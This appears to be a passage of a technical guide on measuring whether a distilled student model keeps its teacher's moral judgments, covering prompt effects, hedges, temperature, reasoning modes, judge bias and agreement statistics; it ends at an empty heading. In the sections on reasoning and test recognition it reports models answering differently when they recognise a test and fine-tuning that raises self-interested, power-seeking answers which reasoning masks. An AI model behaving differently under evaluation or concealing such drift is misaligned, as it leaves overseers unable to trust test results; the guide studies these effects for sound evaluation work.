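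Some prompt changes flip far more verdicts than others. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed an irrelevant detail or added or removed a sentence, 7.5% of verdicts flipped, about what the models' inconsistency alone would produce. Retelling the dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8%. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If a teacher and student differed that much in their sensitivity to where the instructions are placed, the placement alone could make the student appear to have drifted from its teacher.

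Small models may answer less consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters three versions of each moral scenario while holding the ethical theory fixed. Up to 78% of the paired answers contradicted each other. The versions stressed slightly different tensions, though, so some contradictions may have been reasonable responses to different questions.

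Text unrelated to the dilemma can also shift a model's verdict. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant distractors, half of them short stories and half images. An unpleasant story might describe a bad smell. They placed each story before MoralChoice scenarios and measured the probability that the model chose the action that followed the moral rule. In Llama-3.2-3B, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in low-ambiguity scenarios. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so much of the drop seems to have come from adding any story at all. On two other sets of moral questions, the small models often showed significant changes, but GPT-4.1, by far the largest model tested, did not.

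A large teacher and a small student could therefore diverge because of an introductory paragraph that has nothing to do with values. It is safest to put each case in a fresh conversation with as little other text as possible. Each case should be tested in several paraphrases, all in one language, since language can affect how strongly a model judges. The tester should check the system prompt even if they leave it blank, because some models' software inserts a default. If the teacher wrote the student's training answers under a special system prompt, the tester should measure the teacher both with and without that prompt, because the student may have learned the judgments that the prompt produced.

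### Forced choices, hedges and refusals

A forced choice makes a model pick a side even if it would otherwise answer "it depends". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Stated preferences are the values a model ranks highly when asked in the abstract, and revealed preferences are the values its choices favour in concrete dilemmas. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs and to resolve 3,000 dilemmas, then computed the rank correlation between the two orderings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

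With forced choices in both parts, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. When the researchers let models answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and ignored those answers, it rose to about 0.7. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because some now took a side so rarely that little was left to rank. The gap between what a model states and what it chooses thus depended heavily on the answers it was allowed to give. (Putting a model's own stated ranking in its system prompt didn't reliably close the gap, and for the Claude models it consistently widened it.)

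The same problem affects comparisons between teacher and student. Suppose each model replies to one dilemma 100 times. The teacher gives 54 "acceptable", 36 "unacceptable" and 10 hedges, while the student gives 30, 20 and 50.

| Treatment of hedges | Teacher | Student | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 | 0.60 | Faithful copy |
| Split them evenly between the verdicts | 0.59 | 0.55 | Slight softening |
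| Count them as not "acceptable" | 0.54 | 0.30 | Shift towards honesty |

Published studies differ on how to count replies that give no clear verdict. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) splits replies without a valid answer evenly among the options. Kaplan counted hedges as not aligned, which makes sense when a safe answer must be clear but would distort a study of edge cases. It is best to report the share of hedges and the share of refusals separately, and to compute the judgment probability from the remaining replies. In the example, the student has kept the teacher's leaning but become much less willing to state it, and a single number would hide one of those facts. If a model hedges almost every time it is asked about a case, the few remaining verdicts give little evidence of its judgment, and the tester should mark the case as unmeasured.

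Free text lets a model hedge or explain itself, but the evaluator then has to work out its verdict. Studies seem to conflict on whether this works. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma with no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from those under the structured prompt, and up to 21% of replies contained no verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* instead asked models to state in their own words which of two courses they would take. Two judge models from different families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, and they never found opposite decisions in the same reply.

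The difference probably comes from the request. Users who ask for a decision usually get one, but those who only describe a quarrel may want sympathy or advice. For a drift test, it makes sense to ask for a decision in free text and also run a forced choice with swapped options on the same cases. If only the forced choice shows a change, the answer format is the first thing to suspect.

### Token probabilities, samples and temperature

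When a model's software provides token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of "A" or "B" directly instead of asking a hundred times. The tester has to add up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same answer, as Shaw and colleagues did with capital and lower-case letters. Some services provide only part of the distribution. For instance, OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens in the experiments for *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025).

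The first token doesn't always predict the full answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked an OLMo model each opinion question 100 times and found that its token probabilities closely matched its sampled answers. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95% to 99% of items when asked to rate general statements, but an OLMo model did so for as few as 58%. OLMo models matched closely in the first study but less well in the second, so the match evidently depends on the task as well as the model. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found close agreement in a compact format where the model's action nearly always followed from its answer token.

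A tester should therefore compare sampling with reading probabilities on a few dozen cases for each model. If the teacher is available only through a service that doesn't provide probabilities, sampling both models is safer than sampling one and reading probabilities from the other. Sampling is also necessary when a model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final token reflects only one chain of reasoning.

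A lower temperature multiplies the log-odds between two verdicts, as in the comparison with student B. Suppose the tester samples the teacher at 1.0 and the student at 0.7, perhaps because those are the defaults. Even if the student is a perfect copy, its log-odds will be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the teacher's, so a verdict the teacher gives with probability 0.80 will have probability 0.88 in the student. The student will seem to have sharpened the teacher's judgments, although only the temperature differs.

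Low temperatures also make minority verdicts easier to miss. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a 10% probability at a temperature of 1 drops to about 4% at 0.7, which gives it an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples, compared with 59% at a temperature of 1. A tester can convert results from one temperature to another only when the verdict is a single token with no reasoning before it.

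### Reasoning on and off

Many current models can write out their reasoning before answering, and users can often switch this off. Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment shows how much this setting can hide. Kaplan trained several versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason first, and of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Every version received the same 6,000 medical questions and the same amount of training. Versions of the same model differed only in the share of correct answers that Kaplan had replaced with subtly harmful ones.

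The test measured self-interest, a topic unrelated to medicine. It used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require. Drift is the percentage-point difference between how often the model gave the aligned answer and how often a version trained only on correct advice did.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
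|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, a test with reasoning on would have passed a model that was 30 points less aligned when reasoning was off. Its medical answers were harmful 2% of the time when it reasoned and 42% when it did not. Its internal activations had also moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful version, measured along a direction associated with power-seeking.

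Part of the difference is a ceiling effect. With reasoning on, the version trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer 96.6% of the time, so log-odds give a fairer comparison. With reasoning off, the aligned rate fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a drop of about 1.7 in log-odds. The same log-odds drop from 96.6% would have been about 12 percentage points. The actual drop was about 1 point, so reasoning hid most of the drift even after allowing for the ceiling.

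Little reasoning was needed to reduce drift. In a separate run at the 75% share, drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, even though most of the reasoning was cut off at that limit before it was finished. Kaplan then tested whether the content mattered by replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. (An earlier attempt used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip.) Drift at the 75% share was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning.

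The model's own reasoning clearly hid more than filler did, so the content of the reasoning mattered. It is less certain that filler hid anything, because its difference from no reasoning was distinguishable from zero in only one of four comparisons, which Kaplan added after seeing the data. The test also doesn't show why reasoning helps. Reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again, or training on answers without reasoning may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned its way to a selfish conclusion and then hid it, and found that pattern in under 2% of replies.

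That second explanation matters for distillation because many students train only on their teacher's final answers. Such a student might depart from its teacher's judgments when it answers directly but appear to keep them when it reasons. Kaplan's questions had clear right answers and the training data was deliberately harmful, so the size of the effect may not carry over to edge cases. But the experiment still justifies measuring both teacher and student with reasoning on and with it off, and reporting the two results separately.

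The tester should also record how much each model reasoned and how many replies it left unfinished. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls at its low-effort setting. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan's Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded those replies and asked again, which may have left some of the drift out of the results, because the longest deliberations seemed to show more of it.

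### When a judge's errors cancel

A language model that reads the replies and labels the verdicts will make mistakes. Kaplan argues that a constant bias cancels in a comparison, so the judge needn't be more capable than the models it judges. Suppose a judge mistakes 10% of "unacceptable" replies for "acceptable" and makes no other errors. If both models actually answer "acceptable" 60% of the time, both are measured at 64%, and the difference is correctly zero. If the student has fallen to 40%, it is measured at 46%, so a true change of 20 points looks like 18. In general, if the judge's error rates for the two verdicts are the same for both models, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 1 minus the sum of those rates, so the errors can hide some real drift but can't create any.

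The errors will vary between teacher and student if they depend on something that differs between the two, such as style. Kaplan's classifier did poorly on replies that misunderstood the question because it still assigned them a verdict, and a small student will probably produce more of those replies than its teacher. Blunter phrasing can have a similar effect. After the training by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the share of indirect replies to everyday advice questions fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, so a judge that misreads indirect replies would make more mistakes on the model before training than after.

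A judge may also favour models related to it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small students on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those teachers judge which student gave better answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, each gave its own student a win rate about 24% to 28% above the average of the win rates the two judges gave that student. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no such bias. These judges were rating quality, which leaves more room for taste than identifying a stated verdict does. Still, the teacher is a poor choice to judge its own student, and a model from a third family is safer.

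Letting each model label its own replies is worse, because training can change the judge. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used their model to compare arguments as well as write them. The share of pairs on which it failed to reach a consistent preference rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% afterwards. One fixed judge should label all the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and people should check a sample from each model separately. If the judge's error rates differ between the two samples, its errors won't cancel when the models are compared.

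### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may answer differently from how it would answer a real user. This matters most for the comparison if the teacher and student differ in how often they recognise the test. Kaplan reviews research which found that larger models are better at this. A large teacher might therefore give its most careful answers while a small student answered as usual, and the gap would look like drift. The test could also miss a real difference, if both models answer carefully during it and differ only outside it.

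Two judge models rated Kaplan's own questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. But the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. Explicit mentions of being tested did not track drift either. They appeared in the reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions, both before fine-tuning and in every version trained on medical advice. They rose to 75% when Kaplan put 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and that condition produced no drift. These results make it less likely that test recognition explains the findings, but they cannot rule out that a model is deliberately hiding a change.

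A realistic setting makes a dilemma look less like a test, but it changes other things too. *ABHBench* presents one dilemma, whether to shoot an android in exchange for information, both as a short text and as a game scene with dialogue and images. OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot in 87.3% of the text trials and in none of the game trials, and the choices of nine of the 12 models changed significantly between formats. The game scene also supplied far more context, so the difference may not be due to models recognizing the text version as a test. If the student will advise real users, some cases should be written as ordinary requests for help. The sweater dilemma, for example, could be a message from someone whose friend is waiting for an answer.

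## Agreement rates and what they miss

Once both models have answered the same cases under the same conditions, the simplest comparison is an agreement rate, the share of cases on which they give the same verdict. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, used agreement rates to check how closely distilled students follow their teachers. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest students by up to 10%, but in mathematics, students that scored higher did not agree with their teachers significantly more often. An agreement rate measures copying more directly than a score does. But on edge cases where the teacher's own verdict varies, a student that exaggerates the teacher's preference for one verdict can have a higher agreement rate than a perfect copy.

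### Modal and sampled agreement

Modal agreement is the share of cases on which the teacher's most common verdict is also the student's. For $N$ cases with modal verdicts $m_i^T$ and $m_i^S$, it is

$$A_{\text{modal}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[m_i^T=m_i^S\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Sampled agreement is the share of cases on which a single answer from the teacher matches a single answer from the student. If the teacher answers "acceptable" to case *i* with probability $p_i$ and the student with probability $q_i$, they match when both answer "acceptable" or both answer "unacceptable", so the expected rate is

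$$A_{\text{sampled}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_iq_i+(1-p_i)(1-q_i)\right]$$

Testers sometimes set the temperature to 0 so that a model always picks its most probable token. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares old and new model versions this way so that the answers are reproducible. When the verdict is a single token, asking once at temperature 0 gives the model's most probable verdict, but a 51/49 split between verdicts looks the same as a 99/1 split.

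### Self-agreement

A perfect copy has $q=p$, so its expected agreement with the teacher on one case is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A perfect copy agrees with its teacher at the same rate as the teacher's self-agreement, the chance that the teacher gives the same verdict twice on the same case. At a judgment probability of 0.60, that rate is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, so even a perfect copy contradicts its teacher 48% of the time. The rate is 82% at 0.90 and never falls below 50%.

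The same average self-agreement rate can come from very different patterns of answers. The least consistent model in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* repeated its answer 85.6% of the time. It would get that rate if it split its answers 92/8 on every case, or if it always gave the same answer on 71% of cases and split evenly on the rest. Only repeated answers to each case can distinguish these two patterns.

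With more than two possible verdicts, self-agreement is the sum of their squared probabilities, and it can fall well below 50%. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) had models handle simulated customers who wanted to return goods under ambiguous clauses of Amazon's policy. There were seven possible outcomes, including a refund, a replacement and a refusal. Two runs of GPT-4.1 on the same scenario ended the same way 69.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B, though some of the variation between runs may have come from the simulated customer.

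A fair comparison of agreement between models with agreement among one model's own runs uses pairs of answers in both cases, because four answers all match less often than two. If a model chose among three outcomes with equal probability, two of its runs would match 33% of the time, but four would all match only 4% of the time. All four models in the study reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, but this doesn't by itself show that they differ from one another far more than from themselves.

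### The five dilemmas, scored

The table applies these rates to the three students from the earlier example.

| | Student A (faithful copy) | Student B (sharpened) | Student C (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement with the teacher | 54% | 59% | 53% |
| Modal agreement with the teacher | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Student's self-agreement | 54% | 72% | 62% |

Sampled agreement ranks the sharpened student first. When the teacher leans towards "acceptable", the agreement rate keeps rising until the student's probability of giving that verdict reaches 1. A student that always gives the teacher's most likely verdict therefore gets the highest score, which would be 63% here, even though it reproduces none of the teacher's uncertainty.

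The same rate barely reflects student C's shift, for two reasons. First, when the teacher is near an even split, the student's probability has little effect on agreement. On the first dilemma, student C's probability falls by 26 points, but agreement drops only from 52% to 47%. Second, the teacher already leaned towards "unacceptable" on dilemmas 3 and 5, so a stricter student agrees with it more, and those gains offset most of the losses on the other dilemmas.

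Modal agreement catches the shift only because the teacher's leaning was weak enough to reverse in three cases. If the teacher had answered "acceptable" 80% of the time, the same shift would have left the student at 58%, and the modal verdict would have stayed the same. Modal agreement can't detect sharpening, because sharpening never moves a case across 50%.

The tester also has to estimate the modal verdict, and on close cases the estimate is often wrong. If the tester asks each model 15 times per dilemma, even a perfect copy will match the teacher's apparent modal verdict on only about 74% of these five dilemmas on average. If the tester asks 101 times, the average rises to about 93%.

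Combining sampled agreement with both models' self-agreement gives a better measure. For any case with two verdicts,

$$\frac{\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]+\left[q^2+(1-q)^2\right]}{2}-\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

Subtracting the sampled agreement from the average of the two models' self-agreements gives the squared difference between their judgment probabilities. Averaged over the five dilemmas, this is 0 for student A, 0.035 for B and 0.053 for C. The square roots give typical differences of 19 percentage points for B and 23 for C. Each model has to answer each case at least twice so that its self-agreement can be measured. The result shows that B and C have both changed, but a direct comparison of the probabilities is needed to show that B sharpened while C drifted.

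### Correcting for chance

Two models that answer "acceptable" to nearly everything will agree often, even if they never make exceptions for the same cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $A_o$, subtracts the agreement $A_e$ expected from each model's overall share of each verdict, and divides by the most that could have been gained:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

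Like Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, two of the human annotators chose the same action in 65% of dilemmas. Expected agreement was about 50%, so kappa was about (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

Agreement expected by chance is usually lower when there are more verdicts to choose from, so the same raw rate can give a higher kappa. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared models' verdicts under different structured prompts, using five categories of blame. Agreement was 67.6% and kappa was 0.55, which implies an expected agreement of about 28%. Two annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* agreed about as often, at 68%, but their kappa was only 0.36.

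Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. Suppose the teacher and student each answer "acceptable" on 50 of 100 cases and agree on 90. Expected agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.80. Now suppose each answers "acceptable" on 95 cases, with no exceptions in common. They still agree on 90, but expected agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is −0.05. The low value correctly reflects that the models share no exceptions. But a single shared exception would raise kappa to 0.16, so the result depends on a handful of cases.

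Cohen's kappa also partly discounts a directional shift. It calculates expected agreement from each model's own share of "acceptable" verdicts, so a student that has become much stricter is expected to agree with its teacher less. Scott's pi, a similar statistic, uses the average of the two shares. On sampled verdicts for the five dilemmas, student C scores 0.06 on Cohen's kappa and 0.01 on Scott's pi. Scott's pi is the better choice for a drift test, where a general move towards strictness should count against the student.

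### CAPA, and questions without a correct answer

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar correction for language models, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), to measure whether models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone.

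CAPA uses the kappa formula with sampled agreement as $A_o$, computed from the models' probabilities. The expected agreement depends on accuracy. For questions with *k* options,

$$A_e=\bar p_T\,\bar p_S+\frac{(1-\bar p_T)(1-\bar p_S)}{k-1}$$

where $\bar p_T$ and $\bar p_S$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer.

The paper illustrates this with two questions, each with options A and B. One model gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A for the first question and B for the second. Both models prefer A both times, so modal agreement is 100%. Expected agreement is also 100%, so Cohen's kappa is zero divided by zero, which the paper enters as 0. CAPA gives a more sensible result of 0.21. Sampled agreement is 0.61, and expected agreement is 0.505 because each model gives the correct answer an average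 probability of 0.55.

The observed part of CAPA works unchanged on value questions, but the expected part needs a correct answer, and edge cases have none. Treating the teacher's most common verdict as correct ranks the perfect copy last. On the five dilemmas, student A, the perfect copy, scores 0.015, while B scores 0.031 and C scores 0.028. This happens because the expected agreement already includes the student's tendency to follow the teacher's leanings, so the score measures only whether the student is firmest on the same cases as the teacher.

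It is better to calculate expected agreement from each model's overall share of "acceptable" verdicts, which turns CAPA into a probabilistic version of Cohen's kappa. Goel and colleagues describe this version but reject it for multiple-choice tests because the letters A and B mean something different in each question. That objection doesn't apply to a set of dilemmas if the tester codes them consistently, because "acceptable" then means the same thing in each one.

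This version of kappa is 0.08 for student A, 0.19 for B and 0.06 for C, the same order as sampled agreement. Correcting for chance therefore still rewards sharpening. It also makes the perfect copy look almost unrelated to its teacher, because a teacher that is close to evenly split often gives different answers when sampled twice. A kappa near zero on edge cases is evidence of drift only if the teacher scores clearly higher against a second sample of its own answers.

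### Counting flips by direction

An agreement rate counts all disagreements the same way, whether the verdict changes from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" or the reverse. Reporting the two directions separately recovers much of the lost information. The table gives the expected results when the tester asks each model once per dilemma.

| | Teacher "acceptable", student "unacceptable" | Teacher "unacceptable", student "acceptable" | Total |
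|---|---|---|---|
| Student A (faithful copy) | 23% | 23% | 46% |
| Student B (sharpened) | 19% | 21% | 41% |
| Student C (shifted) | 35% | 12% | 47% |

Students A and C have nearly the same total, but C's flips go mostly one way. For a perfect copy, chance produces equal numbers of flips in both directions, so it adds to the total but cancels out of the difference between the two columns. That difference, 23 points for student C, is the average fall in its judgment probability. A tester with only one answer per case can therefore estimate a directional shift, but not scatter or sharpening.

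The two numbers to report are the total share of verdicts that changed in either direction, often called churn, and the net change. If both come from modal verdicts and the models answered often enough to make those verdicts reliable, a net change close to the churn suggests a directional shift, while high churn with little net change suggests scatter. In one comparison by Singh, two compressed versions of the same Qwen model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics questions. Yet 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong between one version and the other, and 8.54% went from wrong to right, for a churn of 17.66%. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median churn was 12% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

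Opposite shifts on different kinds of case can still cancel out in the net change. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 lower-precision versions. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. A student could likewise be stricter than its teacher about lies to friends and more lenient about lies to employers, so the tester should also count flips within each kind of dilemma.

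If there are more than two verdicts, the tester has to decide which changes count as reversals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separated flips that reversed whether the narrator was to blame from flips that only changed who shared the blame. Two annotators sorting models' free-text replies also agreed more often on whether the narrator was at fault (88.7%) than on which of the five categories applied (66.1%).

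### Which answers flip

Answers flip most often when the model's top two options were already close in probability. Dutta and colleagues explained this with the top margin, the gap in probability between those two options. Compression changes all the probabilities slightly, which reverses an answer only if the margin is small. Compressing a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on a knowledge test but only 5.0% of its right ones, and the original model's margins had been smaller on the questions it got wrong. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in social bias questions. Responses with high uncertainty flipped 10% to 20% of the time on most datasets, while those with low uncertainty usually flipped less than 2% of the time. When they trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its responses flipped.

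Edge cases should therefore show many more flips than a general benchmark, even if the student has changed by the same amount on both. The size of the change doesn't determine the number of flips either. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of tokens where the model's top choice changed was about equal to the average amount of probability that had moved between tokens. This rule fails for the students in the example. Student B's judgment probabilities moved by 18 points on average and none of its modal verdicts flipped, while C's moved by 23 points and three of its five modal verdicts flipped. The rule relies on disturbances that push margins up as often as down, which neither sharpening nor a directional shift does.

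*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared flips with changes in probability by asking successive versions of two models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points overall, with reliable improvement on 11.0% of the questions and reliable decline on 10.3%. Comparing a single answer from each version at temperature 0 missed 42% of the 425 questions on which performance changed reliably. It also showed a change on 329 questions, but 25% of those had not changed reliably.

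However, Cacioli's definition of "reliably" is too loose for edge cases. For the Llama pair, it counts any change of more than about 17 points on any question. With ten answers from each version, a question that both versions have a 50% chance of getting right would pass that threshold by chance about half the time, so some of the 425 changes are probably noise. A threshold for edge cases has to allow for the greater variation near an even split.

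### Retrained copies of one model

Cui and Pei's experiments suggested that two students of the same teacher would disagree with each other to some extent. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity or, when one model replaces another in a product, churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models can disagree often even when they train on the same dataset, because training involves chance. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) retrained the same image classifiers and found that the copies disagreed even about images they classified correctly, though more often about those they got wrong.

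In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, five times per task. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. Any two copies gave the same answer on 98% of examples in a sentiment task but on only 68% in COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question. The copies' average accuracy on COPA was 73%, so we would expect about 60% agreement from their accuracies alone. Corrected for that, their agreement was only about 0.2 on the kappa scale.

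Part of the disagreement between copies can come from the test itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solved them in 32 attempts, then repeated the sorting. The overlap between the resulting sets (problems in both divided by problems in either) was 0.75 for models trained with different seeds and 0.80 for a single model tested twice. Retesting one unchanged model therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing differently trained ones. Before attributing disagreement to a student's training, a tester should measure how much the student disagrees with itself when retested.

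### Separate rates for clear and edge cases

Anchors and edge cases need separate scores even after a correction for chance agreement. If two models agree on all 50 anchors and on 25 of 50 edge cases, and each model splits its verdicts evenly between two options in both groups, kappa is 0.50 over all 100 cases but 0 on the edge cases alone.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five leading models on 100 moral scenarios. With reasoning off or at its minimum, their overall agreement was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for several judges. The models were unanimous on 79 of the scenarios, but alpha was 0.08 on the other 21.

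The contrast comes partly from how Madur chose the groups. A scenario counted as disputed if at least one of the five models dissented, so at most six of the ten pairs of models could agree on it. The average was 5.4 pairs, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter. The tester should label cases "clear" or "edge" without using the answers being scored, as when choosing the cases. The tester should then report each group's agreement rate beside the teacher's self-agreement on the same cases, since 54% would be alarming on anchors but is what a perfect copy scores on the five dilemmas.

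## Comparing probabilities to separate sharpening from drift

An agreement rate can show that a student has changed, but it can't reliably show how. Judgment probabilities hold more information. They are usually compared using a divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of probabilities as a single number and so has some of the same weakness. Fitting a line through the two models' log-odds works better because it measures sharpening, directional shift and scatter separately.

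### Measuring the distance between two models

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which many distillation methods minimise during training, can also serve as a measurement afterwards. If the teacher gives the verdict "acceptable" with probability *p* and the student gives it with probability *q*, the forward divergence on that case is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,S)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

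The divergence is measured in nats. On the first of the five dilemmas, the teacher's probability is 0.60 and sharpened student B's is 0.77. The first term is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.77), or −0.15, and the second is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.23), or 0.22, so the divergence is 0.07 nats.

The table adds a fourth student, D, whose judgments are scattered. Its log-odds are 1.2 above the teacher's on dilemmas 1 and 3, 1.2 below on dilemmas 2 and 5, and the same on dilemma 4. Its probabilities on dilemmas 1 to 5 are therefore 0.83, 0.41, 0.69, 0.55 and 0.11.

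| Dilemma | Student B (sharpened) | Student C (shifted) | Student D (scattered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three students are about 0.12 nats from the teacher. More data would not separate them, because these figures come from the exact probabilities.

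KL divergence also has a practical problem. If the student answers "unacceptable" ten times out of ten on a case where the teacher sometimes answers "acceptable", the estimate is infinite. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two, *M*:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. It is the safer choice for small samples, but it doesn't show whether the change is sharpening or drift. Its average is 0.026 for student B and 0.029 for both C and D.

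Published divergences have the same limit. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students on the full output probabilities of teachers, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher became more capable, but divergence alone doesn't show whether the students ended up more certain than the teacher, less certain, or wrong in some other way.

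### Two-sample tests on free text

Some tests compare whole replies, so nobody has to extract a verdict first. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built one to check whether companies that sell access to an open model are really serving that model. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each model and between the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_T,y_T')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_S,y_S')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_T,y_S)]$$

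Here *k* is a similarity score for two replies to the same prompt, and each expectation is an average over pairs. The version of *k* that worked best counts the positions where two replies have the same token. To get a p-value, the tester can pool the replies, repeatedly shuffle which model each one is assigned to, recompute the MMD after each shuffle, and find how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

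For bare verdicts, with a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the MMD on one case is exactly 2(*p* − *q*)². This is twice the earlier result for average self-agreement minus sampled agreement, so the test is related to the agreement rate.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or watermarked its output. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and had it continue Wikipedia paragraphs, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples.

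That sensitivity is a drawback for distillation. A student that writes "that's fine" where its teacher writes "that would be acceptable" can fail the test even if their judgments are identical. Nearly every student differs from its teacher in wording, so a positive result on free text is weak evidence that their judgments differ. The test is more useful on extracted verdicts, though even there it can only detect a difference and estimate its size.

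*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that might reveal slightly more. It takes one reply from the model under test and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the tested reply among the others by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. A sharpened student should produce too many replies to which its teacher assigns high probability, but a student that merely writes more blandly might too.

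### Fitting a line through the log-odds

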